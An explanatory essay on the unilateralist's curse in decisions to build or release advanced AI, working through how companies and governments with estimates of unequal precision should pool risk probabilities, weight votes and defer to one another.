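# How to pool AI risk estimates of unequal reliability

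## The unilateralist's curse when all estimates are equally noisy

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take harmful steps too often when any one member can act alone on its own judgement. It can arise even when no member is malicious or selfish. If ten laboratories could each publish a dangerous result and nine of them judge that publication would do more harm than good, the result still gets published if the tenth disagrees. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is the standard account. One of its historical cases is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not.

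Advanced AI fits the pattern because several companies and governments could each build or release a dangerous system, and each judges the danger from its own tests and arguments. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that institutions weaken the curse in much of ordinary life. A chemist can put forward a promising drug molecule despite a warning of side effects, because it must go through a long series of trials before it reaches patients. The curse matters, he argued, for rare but enormous disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, which have no such filter. He put future AI in all three categories but explicitly excluded the AI of 2016. He added that people who estimate rare disasters have little data and rely on their models, so their conclusions vary widely, which makes the curse worse.

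An actor here is any company, state or group that can take the risky step on its own. Its value estimate is its judgement of how good (positive) or bad (negative) the step would be for everyone.

### How an estimate goes wrong

Suppose a parcel weighs exactly 10 kg, and four cheap scales show 9, 11, 9 and 11 kg. This random scatter around the true weight is called noise, and it would average out over many readings. Its variance is the average squared distance of the readings from their mean, here 1, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 1 kg. Four better scales show 9.5, 10.5, 9.5 and 10.5 kg, so their standard deviation is 0.5 kg and their variance is 0.25. Precision is one divided by the variance, so halving the typical error quadruples the precision, from 1 for the cheap scales to 4 for the better ones.

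If someone leaves a 2 kg tray on each of the better scales, the readings become 11.5 and 12.5. Their variance is still 0.25 and their precision still 4, but they now centre on 12. This constant 2 kg error is bias, which precision doesn't measure and more weighings with the tray in place won't remove.

A prior is the range of values someone considers likely before seeing any readings. If a courier knows that parcels of this sort weigh between 8 and 12 kg, and a noisy scale shows 14 kg, the sensible guess lies between the reading and the usual weight. The noisier the scale, the closer the guess should be to the usual weight.

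### The model

Bostrom and colleagues assume N actors who all want the step to happen if and only if its true value, V, is positive. V is the same whoever takes the step. Each actor has only an estimate of V, which equals V plus an error. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution, and F(d) is the probability that an error is no larger than d. A naive actor takes the step whenever its estimate is above zero, so its acting threshold is zero.

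Let V be negative, so that the step would do harm. An actor goes wrong if its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, that is, larger than −V. It rightly holds back with probability F(−V). Since the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times, and the harmful step happens with probability

1 − F(−V)^N.

If V = −1 and the errors are normal (bell-curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the harm is as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, and the formula gives a 16% chance of the harmful step with one actor, 29% with two, 40% with three and 49.9% with four. Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% at four actors, but they are rounding; it first passes 50% at five, where it is 58%. It is 97% with twenty actors, the number of nations in their example of one country cooling the planet against the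 judgement of nineteen others. For a given number of actors, the probability depends only on the ratio of harm to noise. If everyone's standard deviation were 2, the chance of the same harmful step with four actors would be 77%.

The probability that at least one actor takes a harmful action rises towards certainty as the number of actors, N, grows, unless their errors have an upper limit too small to make the action look beneficial.

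Having more actors makes a good step less likely to be missed. If V = +1, a single actor wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but four actors miss the step only if all four estimate its value as negative, which happens about 0.06% of the time. So the group leans towards action although no member does. If any one member can block a step, as when every signatory must ratify a treaty, the most pessimistic estimate decides and the group leans towards inaction.

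The lean toward action comes from selecting the highest estimate. Among two actors with errors of standard deviation 1, the higher estimate exceeds the truth by 0.56 on average; among three, the highest exceeds it by 0.85, and among four by 1.03. The average of the same estimates gets closer to the truth as the group grows, which is why Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, the result that large groups of fairly competent, independent judges tend to be right. In a note to their working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out that, separately from this selection effect, general optimism would add to the danger, since even a lone actor would then act too readily. General pessimism could offset the curse in a small group, but in a large enough group somebody's error will still be big enough to outweigh the pessimism.

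### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor in this position should lower its chance of acting alone just enough that the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to do this.

The best remedy, where it works, is for actors to share their data and reasoning and then act on a joint estimate. But communication takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and the information itself may be hazardous, as with the design of a pathogen. Even people who have read the same briefing and discussed it often still disagree.

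If the actors cannot communicate, each can require a higher estimate of the step's value before acting. The reasoning comes from auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so a careful bidder values the prize on the assumption that everyone else bid less. An actor considering a risky step can likewise assume that all the others will hold back, because its choice makes a difference only in that case. If they do hold back, their evidence was probably less favorable than its own.

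Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a prior with mean 0 and variance 1 and noise of variance 1. A lone actor with an estimate of 0.6 should halve it, because prior and evidence are equally informative, and 0.3 is still positive, so it should act. Its threshold is zero. With two actors, the estimate of 0.6 counts only in the cases where the other estimate fell short, and those cases are on average worse. The best common threshold T is the point where the two considerations cancel: given that one's own estimate is exactly T and everyone else's is below T, the expected value of the step is zero. That point is 0.54 for two actors and about 1 for four. (Solving the same condition for three gives 0.82.)

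*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, extends this reasoning using a simpler kind of evidence. Each actor gets a "good" or "bad" signal, which is right with probability p, and good and bad steps are equally likely beforehand. Suppose p is 75% and there are three actors who all follow their signals. If one sees "good", its choice matters only if the other two hold back, which means they saw "bad". The step then has a 25% chance of being good, so the actor should hold back too. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone holds back whatever they saw, and the others' inaction carries no information. The actor then has only its own signal to go on, which favours acting. The actors can escape this circle by randomising whether they act on a "good" signal. With fifteen actors, each should do so only about 15% of the time.

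By the post's formulas, fifteen actors who reason carefully but in isolation still take a harmful step about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they naively follow their signals. A majority vote among the same fifteen would err about 2% of the time. The post is right that the curse in its extreme form affects only naive actors, but careful reasoning in isolation is much less reliable than a majority vote.

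The last remedy leaves beliefs alone and changes only who acts on them. Under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", an actor may still think the step is good while deferring to an existing law, a vote or one designated member of the group. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which the tallest member decides, to show how little the choice of member matters in their model. This removes the group's bias towards action, because one unbiased actor is as likely to err in one direction as in the other. They do not recommend the rule, since nobody would accept it and it offers no protection if the tallest member judges badly. They prefer a majority vote, which in effect follows the median estimate and so ignores outliers. If no vote is possible, each actor can estimate how one would go. American microbiologists set a precedent for waiting on a group decision in 1974, when they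 agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975.

The table compares the remedies for three actors whose errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The percentages are calculated directly from the model, whereas Bostrom and colleagues plot payoffs for five actors.

| Rule | Harmful step (V = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V = +1) fails to happen |
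| --- | --- | --- |
| Each acts if its own estimate is above 0 | 40% | 0.4% |
| Each acts if its own estimate is above 0.82 | 10% | 8% |
| One designated actor decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 7% | 7% |
| All act on the average estimate | 4% | 4% |

Every remedy for the curse prevents some good actions along with the harmful ones. Whether it helps overall depends on what else restrains the actors. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history casts doubt on their principle, since mavericks and whistleblowers did much good that their peers would have voted down. They reply in part that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also suggest that past societies may have deferred to authority so much that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. Where similar deference persists, removing the curse could do harm.

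### Where equal noise enters

All the numbers so far depend on the assumption that everyone's errors follow the same distribution. This assumption is easy to miss because it appears as a single F without a subscript.

The assumption of equal noise matters most for the average. In the five-actor comparison, actors who fully share information act on the group's best joint estimate, which a note in the 2013 working paper describes as "simply the average" of the individual estimates. The best estimate is the value of V that makes the observed estimates most probable. With normal errors, this value minimises the sum of the squared gaps between V and each estimate, with each squared gap divided by that estimate's variance. If all the variances are equal, dividing by them doesn't change which value is best, and the answer is the plain average. Lecture slides from the University of Washington derive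 this textbook result for samples that share one variance. If the variances are unequal, the best estimate is a weighted average.

The raised threshold is also the same for every actor, which makes sense only if an estimate of 0.7 is equally reliable whoever makes it. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2012), a technical companion to the original paper, makes this assumption explicit. Its actors have the same goals, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and cannot communicate, so they all arrive at the same strategy. Armstrong proves that when they all use the best shared strategy, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. But he grants that it is possible, "indeed plausible", that the group would do better if someone could assign different roles to different actors. He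 was considering actors of equal ability, and the case for different roles is stronger if some actors' estimates are more accurate than others'.

A majority vote depends less on the assumption that all estimates are equally noisy. The 2013 paper cites later work on the jury theorem in which voters need to be better than chance only on average, so a few weak judges do not ruin the result. But the vote still gives the best-informed and worst-informed actors equal weight. Bostrom and colleagues ask whether the electorate should be everyone above some threshold of competence, but a threshold would only determine who votes, and those votes would still count equally.

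They knew that the model is idealised. In another note in the working paper, attached to the thresholds of 0.54 and 1, they acknowledge that real actors probably have different priors and information that is not independent, and may not know how many other actors there are. They do not mention unequal noise in that note, but they add that the model could include the complications they list if it were made far more complex.

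Suppose three actors, A, B and C, make errors with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2, and the step is again harmful, with V = −1. If the tallest actor decides, the harmful step goes ahead 2% of the time when that actor is A, 16% when it is B and 31% when it is C. Choosing by height did no harm earlier only because everyone judged equally well. When actors differ this much, that rule needs replacing, as do the plain average and the common threshold.

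## What it means for an AI risk estimate to be precise

The model gives each actor an estimate of V, the value of the step, with errors that follow a bell curve. Companies and governments that assess AI rarely produce such a number and are more likely to state a probability, such as a 5% chance that releasing a system leads to catastrophe. To weight these probabilities by their precision, we need a scale on which errors in either direction are equally likely and can be equally large.

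### From a probability to a value estimate

Suppose the step brings a gain G if all goes well and a loss L if it ends in catastrophe. An actor that puts the probability of catastrophe at p expects a value of (1 − p)G − pL. This is positive when p is below the break-even level p* = G/(G + L). If the loss is 99 times the gain, p* is 1%.

The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds: 0 for a probability of 50%, −2.94 for 5%, −4.60 for 1% and −6.21 for 0.2%. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, but log-odds have no limit in either direction. The actor's value estimate can then be

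x = log-odds(p*) − log-odds(p),

which is positive exactly when p is below p*. It has the same sign as the expected value of the step but is not proportional to it.

On this scale, an actor's standard deviation determines the factor by which it typically gets the odds wrong, which is about 1.6 for A, 2.7 for B and 7.4 for C. If the true risk is 1%, about two-thirds of the time A's estimate falls between 0.6% and 1.6%, B's between 0.4% and 2.7%, and C's between 0.1% and 7%.

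*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) takes the true probability to be the best one that anyone could work out from all the information available to the whole group. The step will either end in catastrophe or not, but its true risk can still be 1%, because some uncertainty remains even with all that information. Actors' estimates scatter around the true risk because each actor has seen only part of the evidence, and because people are erratic in turning a feeling of certainty into a number.

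Now let p* be 1%. B estimates the risk at 5%, so its x is −1.65, which favors holding back. C estimates the risk at 0.2%, so its x is +1.62, which favors proceeding. B's precision is 1 and C's is 0.25, so weights proportional to precision (derived in the next section) are 80% and 20%. The weighted average of x is −1.00, which converts back to a risk of 2.7%, so the step should not go ahead. With equal weights, the average is −0.02 and the risk is 1.0%, which is practically a tie. If their precisions were swapped, the average would be +0.96 and the risk 0.4%, so the step should go ahead. The two estimates are the same in all three cases, so the decision depends entirely on which one is noisier.

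### Confidence, extremity and calibration

C's estimate of 0.2% means C is very confident that the step is safe, but someone who knows nothing can also give an extreme probability. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of twenty coin flips. Someone with no special knowledge gives each possible sequence a probability of about one in a million, while someone who gives one particular sequence 10% is claiming to know something remarkable about the coin. Likewise, an actor that has tested nothing may answer 0.1% simply because disasters are rare.

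An extreme estimate can still be a sign that the forecaster knows more. A commenter on the post simulated experts who each look at the same unfolding process at a random moment. Those who look later know more, and on average their probabilities are more extreme, so a pooling rule that gives extreme forecasts more influence does better. The rule works because the simulated experts are calibrated by construction, so events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Without some assurance that real forecasters are calibrated, a very low estimate may be only a guess.

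Calibration doesn't guarantee precision. Baron and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on a quarter of days. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who gave 2% to everything that turned out true and 1% to everything that turned out false would separate the two perfectly but be badly calibrated. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) describes the usual goal as making probabilities as sharp (as close to 0 or 1) as possible while keeping them calibrated.

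*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) splits forecasting error into bias, noise and lack of information. The rain forecaster has no bias, and no noise in the paper's narrower sense, but has no information about any particular day. In the model of A, B and C, "noise" covers both erratic judgement and missing evidence, since either moves an estimate away from the best available probability.

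One safe outcome is weak evidence that C's estimate is better than B's. If the step goes ahead and nothing bad happens, the evidence favours C by a factor of only 1.05, because C gave that outcome a probability of 99.8% and B gave it 95%. It would take 47 safe steps, independent of one another and with the same two estimates each time, to favour C by ten to one. A single catastrophe would favour B by 25 to one, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

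### Resilience

Two people can both give an estimate of 50% but differ in how easily new evidence would change it. Someone who has flipped a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads will still say about 50% after ten more flips, but someone who says 50% about a question they have never looked into may say 5% after an hour's reading. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Credal resilience* describes a degree of belief as more resilient the less one expects it to change in response to new evidence. The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote about this property in the 1970s.

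This gives an actor something to report even if it has no track record. C might put the risk at 0.2% and add that thorough further testing would typically move its odds up or down by a factor of seven. If that testing would resolve all the uncertainty that anyone could resolve, C is reporting a standard deviation of about 2 in natural log-odds.

An actor that starts with a firm prior can have a resilient belief even if its evidence is imprecise, because the prior also makes the belief hard to move. Suppose everyone shares a prior with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. An actor with no evidence of its own then expects learning the full truth to move its log-odds by about 1. The figure falls to 0.89 for C once it has taken account of its tests, and to 0.71 for B. (Each is one divided by the square root of the summed precisions of prior and evidence.) B's evidence is four times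 as precise as C's, yet their beliefs are almost equally resilient. To pool them properly, we need to know how precise each actor's own evidence is, and we should count the shared prior only once.

A belief can also resist new evidence because its holder is stubborn. Self-reported resilience is worth asking for, but it is still the actor's assessment of its own judgement.

### Averaging log-odds or averaging probabilities

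The example with B and C averaged log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. Statisticians call this logarithmic pooling. Linear pooling instead averages the probabilities themselves. Statisticians have argued about such rules for decades, and Genest and Zidek (1986) surveyed an already large literature in *Combining Probability Distributions*. The two methods can give very different results. For two forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives a logarithmic pool of about 3%, whereas the plain average is 25%.

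For B's 5% and C's 0.2%, the choice of average matters as much as the choice of weights:

| Weights on B and C | Average of log-odds | Average of probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% and 20% (B is more precise) | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| 50% and 50% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 20% and 80% (C is more precise) | 0.4% | 1.2% |

If the actors average probabilities, the risk stays above the break-even level of 1% in every row. The step could go ahead only if C were more than five times as precise as B.

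The main argument for averaging log-odds is that errors in probabilities are lopsided. Baron and colleagues point out that if the right answer is 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 percentage points but too low by as many as 90. They assume that errors become symmetric on the log-odds scale. For a small risk, the larger errors are overestimates. If the true risk is 1% and a large number of actors as noisy as C estimate it independently, the average of their probabilities is about 4.4%. With actors as noisy as B, it is 1.6%. Adding more actors does not remove this bias, because it comes from averaging probabilities. The average of their log-odds would correspond to a risk of 1%.

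Log-odds also fit the way evidence accumulates, because updating on new evidence by Bayes' rule means adding a number to one's log-odds. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) can therefore interpret logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' evidence. Suppose B and C agree that a new test result is ten times as likely if the step is dangerous as if it is safe. If they average their log-odds with equal weights, they get 9% whether they pool before or after updating on the result. If they average their probabilities, they get 21% if they pool first and 18% if they update first.

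There is also some practical support. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) found in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* that a rule based on log-odds beat several common rules on forecasts of geopolitical events.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* bases its case for averaging probabilities on a different explanation of why experts disagree. It assumes that one expert has taken everything into account, the others add nothing, and we have no idea which is which. Each expert's estimate then has some probability of being right, and the overall risk is the plain average of the estimates. This could describe two AI laboratories whose estimates rest on incompatible theories of how advanced systems will behave.

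Another objection in the post is that logarithmic pooling breaks the rule that probabilities add up to 1. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. If we average the log-odds of each outcome separately, each gets 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. We can rescale them to a third each, but then the first outcome becomes more likely merely because somebody asked about the other two. Linear pooling avoids this problem. *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) cites a theorem that it is the only method in which the group's probability for any event depends solely on the members' probabilities for that same event. The paper adds that linear pooling has drawbacks, including that the result depends on the order of pooling and updating.

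For AI risk, I would worry more about the post's point that one bad source can move an average of log-odds by any amount. If B has 80% of the weight and C has 20%, C can bring the pooled estimate under 1% and reverse B's verdict by putting the risk below about one in 73,000. An actor that wants to proceed has an incentive to report a number that low. If the group averages probabilities with the same weights, B's 5% contributes 4 percentage points, so the total stays above 1% whatever C reports.

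A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their highest expected reward when they report what they believe. Neyman and Roughgarden show that the quadratic rule, which penalises squared distance from the outcome, corresponds to linear pooling, and the logarithmic rule to logarithmic pooling. The quadratic rule treats 1% and 0.1% as nearly the same forecast, whereas the logarithmic rule treats them as very different. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic rule to people who care about that difference, and anyone weighing a catastrophe should care about it.

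But expected harm is proportional to probability, so the average probability matters even if errors are symmetric in log-odds. C's 0.2% is the middle of a wide range. If C knows nothing else about the risk, it should give weight to the possibility that the truth is 2% or 10%, and the average over the whole range is about 1.2%. That is above the break-even level, so C should hold back even on its own evidence. The same correction raises the pooled 2.7% to 3.8%. With the precisions swapped, it raises 0.4% to 0.6%, which is still low enough to proceed. I think this settles most of the dispute for actors like these, who should combine the estimates as log-odds, because the noise is symmetric on that scale, and then average the probability over the remaining uncertainty. If the actors hold rival theories and only one can be right, averaging their probabilities directly is better.

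### Pushing the pooled estimate away from the prior

Both kinds of average can be underconfident. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites earlier proofs that linear pools are, and *Skew-Adjusted Extremization* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2022) reports that the result extends to any average that stays within the range of the individual forecasts. Averaging log-odds corrects the distortion caused by lopsided errors, but Baron and colleagues identify a second cause that it does not correct. Forecasters know that they lack some of the evidence, so they move their answers towards 50%. Each is right to do so, but the group has more evidence than any one member, so the average of their answers is too close to 50%. The standard correction, called extremizing, multiplies the pooled log-odds by a constant greater than one. In Baron and colleagues' data, self-described experts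 needed a smaller constant than other forecasters, presumably because they felt that they were missing less of the evidence.

For rare catastrophes, the result depends heavily on which probability the pooled estimate is pushed away from. If independent evidence brings two actors to 25% each, together they should be at 10% if both started at 50%, but at 50% if both started at 10%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, accordingly push away from the marginal mean, the average expected before any forecaster's evidence comes in. Suppose two laboratories both start at 1%, run independent tests and both arrive at 3%. Their combined evidence implies a risk of 8.7%. Someone who simply doubled the pooled log-odds, which pushes away from 50%, would get 0.1% and let the step go ahead.

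Extremizing also doesn't always improve the pooled estimate. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, for a pooling method closely related to averaging log-odds, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than harm, but it can still do harm. If A, B and C report only what their own evidence shows, with no prior mixed in, there is no reason to extremize because their estimates contain no caution to undo.

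### One-off events and different values

We can measure a scale's precision by weighing the same parcel repeatedly, but nobody will release the same AI system a thousand times to see how often catastrophe follows. The standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 must therefore be estimated from each actor's record on other questions, the quality of its evidence or its resilience. This is a weakness, but plain averaging shares it, because equal weights assume that everyone is equally precise.

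Actors can also disagree about x without disagreeing about the risk. Suppose two actors both estimate the risk at 5%. One thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, so its break-even level p* is 1% and its x is −1.65. The other thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad, so its p* is 10% and its x is +0.75. No amount of testing would bring these two values of x closer, because the actors differ in what they value, but the gap would look like noise to someone who saw only x. The actors should pool their probabilities of catastrophe and argue about p* separately. If either can act alone, the one with the higher p* will go ahead even when every estimate is perfect.

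## Inverse-variance weighting and deference when estimates are shared

Suppose A, B and C tell each other their value estimates and how noisy those estimates are. The standard deviations are 0.5, 1 and 2, so the variances are 0.25, 1 and 4, and the precisions are 4, 1 and 0.25. The three now need a single number to act on.

Each estimate can be thought of as a number of test results. Suppose all three actors use the same crude test, whose results have a variance of 4. C runs it once, B four times and A sixteen times, and each reports the average result. Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, so the reports have variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, as above. If the actors had all 21 results, they would average them, which would give A's report 16/21 of the weight (76%), B's 4/21 (19%) and C's 1/21 (5%). A simple average of the three reports would instead give C's one test as much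 weight as A's sixteen. Weighting the reports in proportion to the actors' precisions, as the average of all 21 results does, is called inverse-variance weighting.

### Minimising the error of the average

Real estimates are not counts of identical tests, but the same weights follow from the variances alone. Let the weights w_A, w_B and w_C add up to 1. Each estimate is V plus that actor's error, so the weighted average is V plus the weighted sum of the three errors. Its mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) is the average of that sum squared. Squaring the sum produces cross-products, such as A's error times B's error, but these average out to zero because the errors are independent and centre on zero. What remains is

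mean squared error = w_A²σ_A² + w_B²σ_B² + w_C²σ_C²,

where σ_A² is A's variance, and so on. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) gives the same formula for a group of any size.

To find the best weights, consider moving a sliver of weight from B to A. The first term grows at the rate 2w_Aσ_A² and the second shrinks at the rate 2w_Bσ_B². If these rates differ, moving weight in one direction or the other reduces the error, so at the minimum they must be equal. The same goes for every other pair. Weight times variance is therefore the same for all three actors, which means that each weight is proportional to one divided by the variance:

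w_A = (1/σ_A²) / (1/σ_A² + 1/σ_B² + 1/σ_C²),

and likewise for B and C. There is only one such minimum, because the error is a bowl-shaped function of the weights. A gets 4/5.25, B gets 1/5.25 and C gets 0.25/5.25, the same 76%, 19% and 5% as before.

With these weights, the mean squared error is one divided by the total precision, or 1/5.25 = 0.19. The pooled estimate has a standard deviation of 0.44, slightly lower than A's 0.5. Precisions add when actors combine independent estimates, so the pool is always more precise than its best member, and every estimate deserves some weight, however noisy it is. The proof uses only the means and variances of the errors, so the errors don't have to follow a bell curve.

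### The same weights from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule leads to the same weights and also shows how to include prior knowledge. Suppose the errors are normal and the actors share a normal prior for V, with mean m and precision p₀. Call the three estimates x_A, x_B and x_C and their precisions p_A, p_B and p_C. The probability of any value of V, given the estimates, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the three errors it would imply. Each of these factors is a bell curve, so multiplying them means adding their exponents. The result is the exponential of minus one half of

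p₀(V − m)² + p_A(V − x_A)² + p_B(V − x_B)² + p_C(V − x_C)².

A sum of quadratics in V is another quadratic in V. The coefficient of V² is the total precision, P = p₀ + p_A + p_B + p_C, and completing the square puts the lowest point at

M = (p₀m + p_Ax_A + p_Bx_B + p_Cx_C) / P.

The actors' updated belief is therefore a bell curve with mean M and variance 1/P. The prior has the same effect as one more actor's estimate, weighted by its own precision. If the prior is so wide that p₀ is close to zero, M is the inverse-variance average.

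Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, derive a more general version, in which the unknown can be a list of quantities. They also show that, when the actors' observations are independent given the truth, someone who combines the actors' conclusions this way reaches the same belief as someone who saw all the raw data. In this model, if A's test results are too hazardous to share, A can share only its estimate and its precision, and the combined estimate will be the same.

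Both derivations assume that the errors are independent, that no actor is biased and that everyone knows the variances. Shared errors would bring back the cross-products, and a bias would add to the error however precise the estimates were. The variances may be the hardest to get right. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* doubts that people in real groups can judge each other's competence, because reputation, age and gender influence whom they regard as an expert.

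### What the weights achieve

The table shows how A, B and C fare under five rules when the actors know the variances and their errors are normal.

| Rule | Harmful step (V = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V = +1) fails to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each acts if its own estimate is above 0 | 43% | 0.1% |
| All act on the simple average | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Majority vote | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| A decides | 2.3% | 2.3% |
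| All act on the precision-weighted average | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The simple average does worse than a majority vote here, although it did better when the actors were equally noisy. This is because C's errors are often large enough to move the average across zero, whereas in a vote C counts only once.

B and C are much noisier than A, but pooling all three with the right weights gives half the error rate of A alone. Most of the improvement comes from B. With the right weights, A and B together would let the harmful step go ahead 1.3% of the time, and adding C lowers this to 1.1%. If the group uses a simple average instead, adding C to A and B raises the rate from 3.7% to 9.5%.

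Good weights help less when the harm is small compared with the noise. If V is −0.25, the step wrongly goes ahead 28% of the time even with precision weights, which make the best use of the evidence, and 31% of the time if A decides.

### When a simple average is worse than the best actor

For two actors, a simple average beats the better one only if the noisier actor's variance is less than three times as large. To prove this, let the better actor's variance be s² and the other's be ks². The simple average gives each a weight of one half, so its variance is

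(s² + ks²)/4 = s²(1 + k)/4.

The simple average's variance is less than s² exactly when 1 + k < 4, or k < 3. This means the noisier actor's standard deviation must be less than about 1.73 times the better actor's. B's variance is four times A's, and C's is four times B's, so k is 4 for both pairs. If the only options are a simple average and the better actor's own estimate, A and B should use A's, and B and C should use B's.

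With precision weights, the variance is s²k/(1 + k), which is always smaller than s². When k is 3, the simple average has the same variance as the better actor's estimate alone, while the weighted average has a variance 25% lower. When k is 1.5, the variance is 0.625s² for the simple average and 0.6s² for the weighted average, so it hardly matters which one the actors use.

The simple average of N actors' estimates beats the best actor's estimate only if their variances add up to less than N² times the smallest variance. For A, B and C, that limit is 2.25, but the variances add up to 5.25.

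The rule may help explain some results from psychology and management research. According to *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments*, studies that compared a simple average with deference to the member who seemed most competent found the average surprisingly reliable. We would expect this if the members of most groups differ less than threefold in variance, but it would also happen if groups often picked the wrong expert.

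### Who defers to whom

If the actors share a prior and know each other's estimates and precisions, they have the same evidence and should end up with the same belief. All three move to the pooled estimate, including A, so B and C do not simply adopt A's view. But the noisier an actor is, the further it has to move. The typical distance between an actor's own estimate and the pooled one is 0.24 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.95 for C. (The average squared distance is the actor's variance minus the pool's variance of 0.19.)

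Suppose only B and C are involved. B reports −1 and C reports +3. B is four times as precise, so the weights are 80% and 20%, and the pooled estimate is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2.

C strongly favoured the step but now expects it to do slightly more harm than good, so it holds back, deferring in both belief and action. B has become less pessimistic but still holds back, as it would have done anyway. A simple average would be +1, and the step would go ahead. C would have to report more than +4 to outweigh B's −1.

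Several noisy actors can match a precise one if their errors are independent. Four Cs have a total precision of 1, so they count as much as one B, and it takes sixteen Cs to match A. Four laboratories that all relied on the same test would count as fewer than four, because they would share that test's errors.

The actors' estimates deserve weight because they are informative, whether or not the actors could take the step. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to act only because they judged the project harmful and so never developed the ability. Leaving them out of a vote or a weighted average would tilt the result towards action, because those who remain would be disproportionately optimistic.

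Agreement depends on the actors sharing a prior. Bostrom and colleagues cite a theorem by Robert Aumann that rational people with the same prior cannot disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. But if B's prior has a mean of −0.5 and C's has a mean of +0.5, both with variance 1, their estimates will still differ after they pool all the evidence from A, B and C, though only by 0.16. This difference matters if the pooled evidence is within about 0.1 of zero, because B would then hold back while C went ahead. The actors would need a rule about who decides, and one of them would have to defer without changing its mind.

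### When the actors can only vote

Actors that won't share their estimates may still be willing to vote on the step. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) shows that when people have the same goal but differ in their ability to identify the right choice, the best decision rule is a vote in which each voter's weight is its log-odds of being right.

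The weights come from Bayes' rule. Suppose V is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and A is right 97.7% of the time, B 84% and C 69%. A "yes" from A is 43 times as likely if the step is good as if it is harmful, so it multiplies the odds that the step is good by 43. A "yes" from B multiplies them by 5.3 and one from C by 2.2. A "no" from any of the three divides the odds by the same factor that its "yes" multiplies them by. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, with weights of 3.76 for A, 1.67 for B and 0.81 for C.

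B and C have a combined weight of 2.48, so A outweighs them. If they both vote yes and A votes no, the step has only a 22% chance of being good, so the best rule is to let A decide. Martini and Sprenger observe that giving one person all the power is usually unacceptable on social grounds but may be acceptable if accuracy is the only aim and that person is by far the most competent. If A's standard deviation were above about 0.7 instead of 0.5, B and C together would outweigh A, and the best rule would be a simple majority.

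Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give an example in which weaker voters are useful. Two members of a group are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one of the best members deciding alone. If each of the best members has a weight of one third and each of the others has one ninth, the group is right 92.7% of the time. The two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

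A weighted vote does not require exact knowledge of everyone's ability, because many different weights would produce the same decisions. In the group of A, B and C, any weights that give A more than half of the total have the same effect. A voter's log-odds weight doesn't depend on who else is in the group, although the voter's power to decide the outcome does. A would decide every vote alongside B and C, but not alongside two others as precise as itself.

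Shapley and Grofman note that if one option is more likely to be right before anyone votes, the weights stay the same but the other option needs more than a bare majority. Suppose harmful steps are nine times as common as good ones. The votes in favour must then outweigh the votes against by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. A's lead over B and C is only 1.28, so A could no longer approve the step without support from B or C. The same margin is right if both kinds of step are equally common but approving a harmful step is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* covers both the voters' competence and the decision-maker's preferences, and identifies when the best rule is a simple majority, a single expert or a weighted or biased vote.

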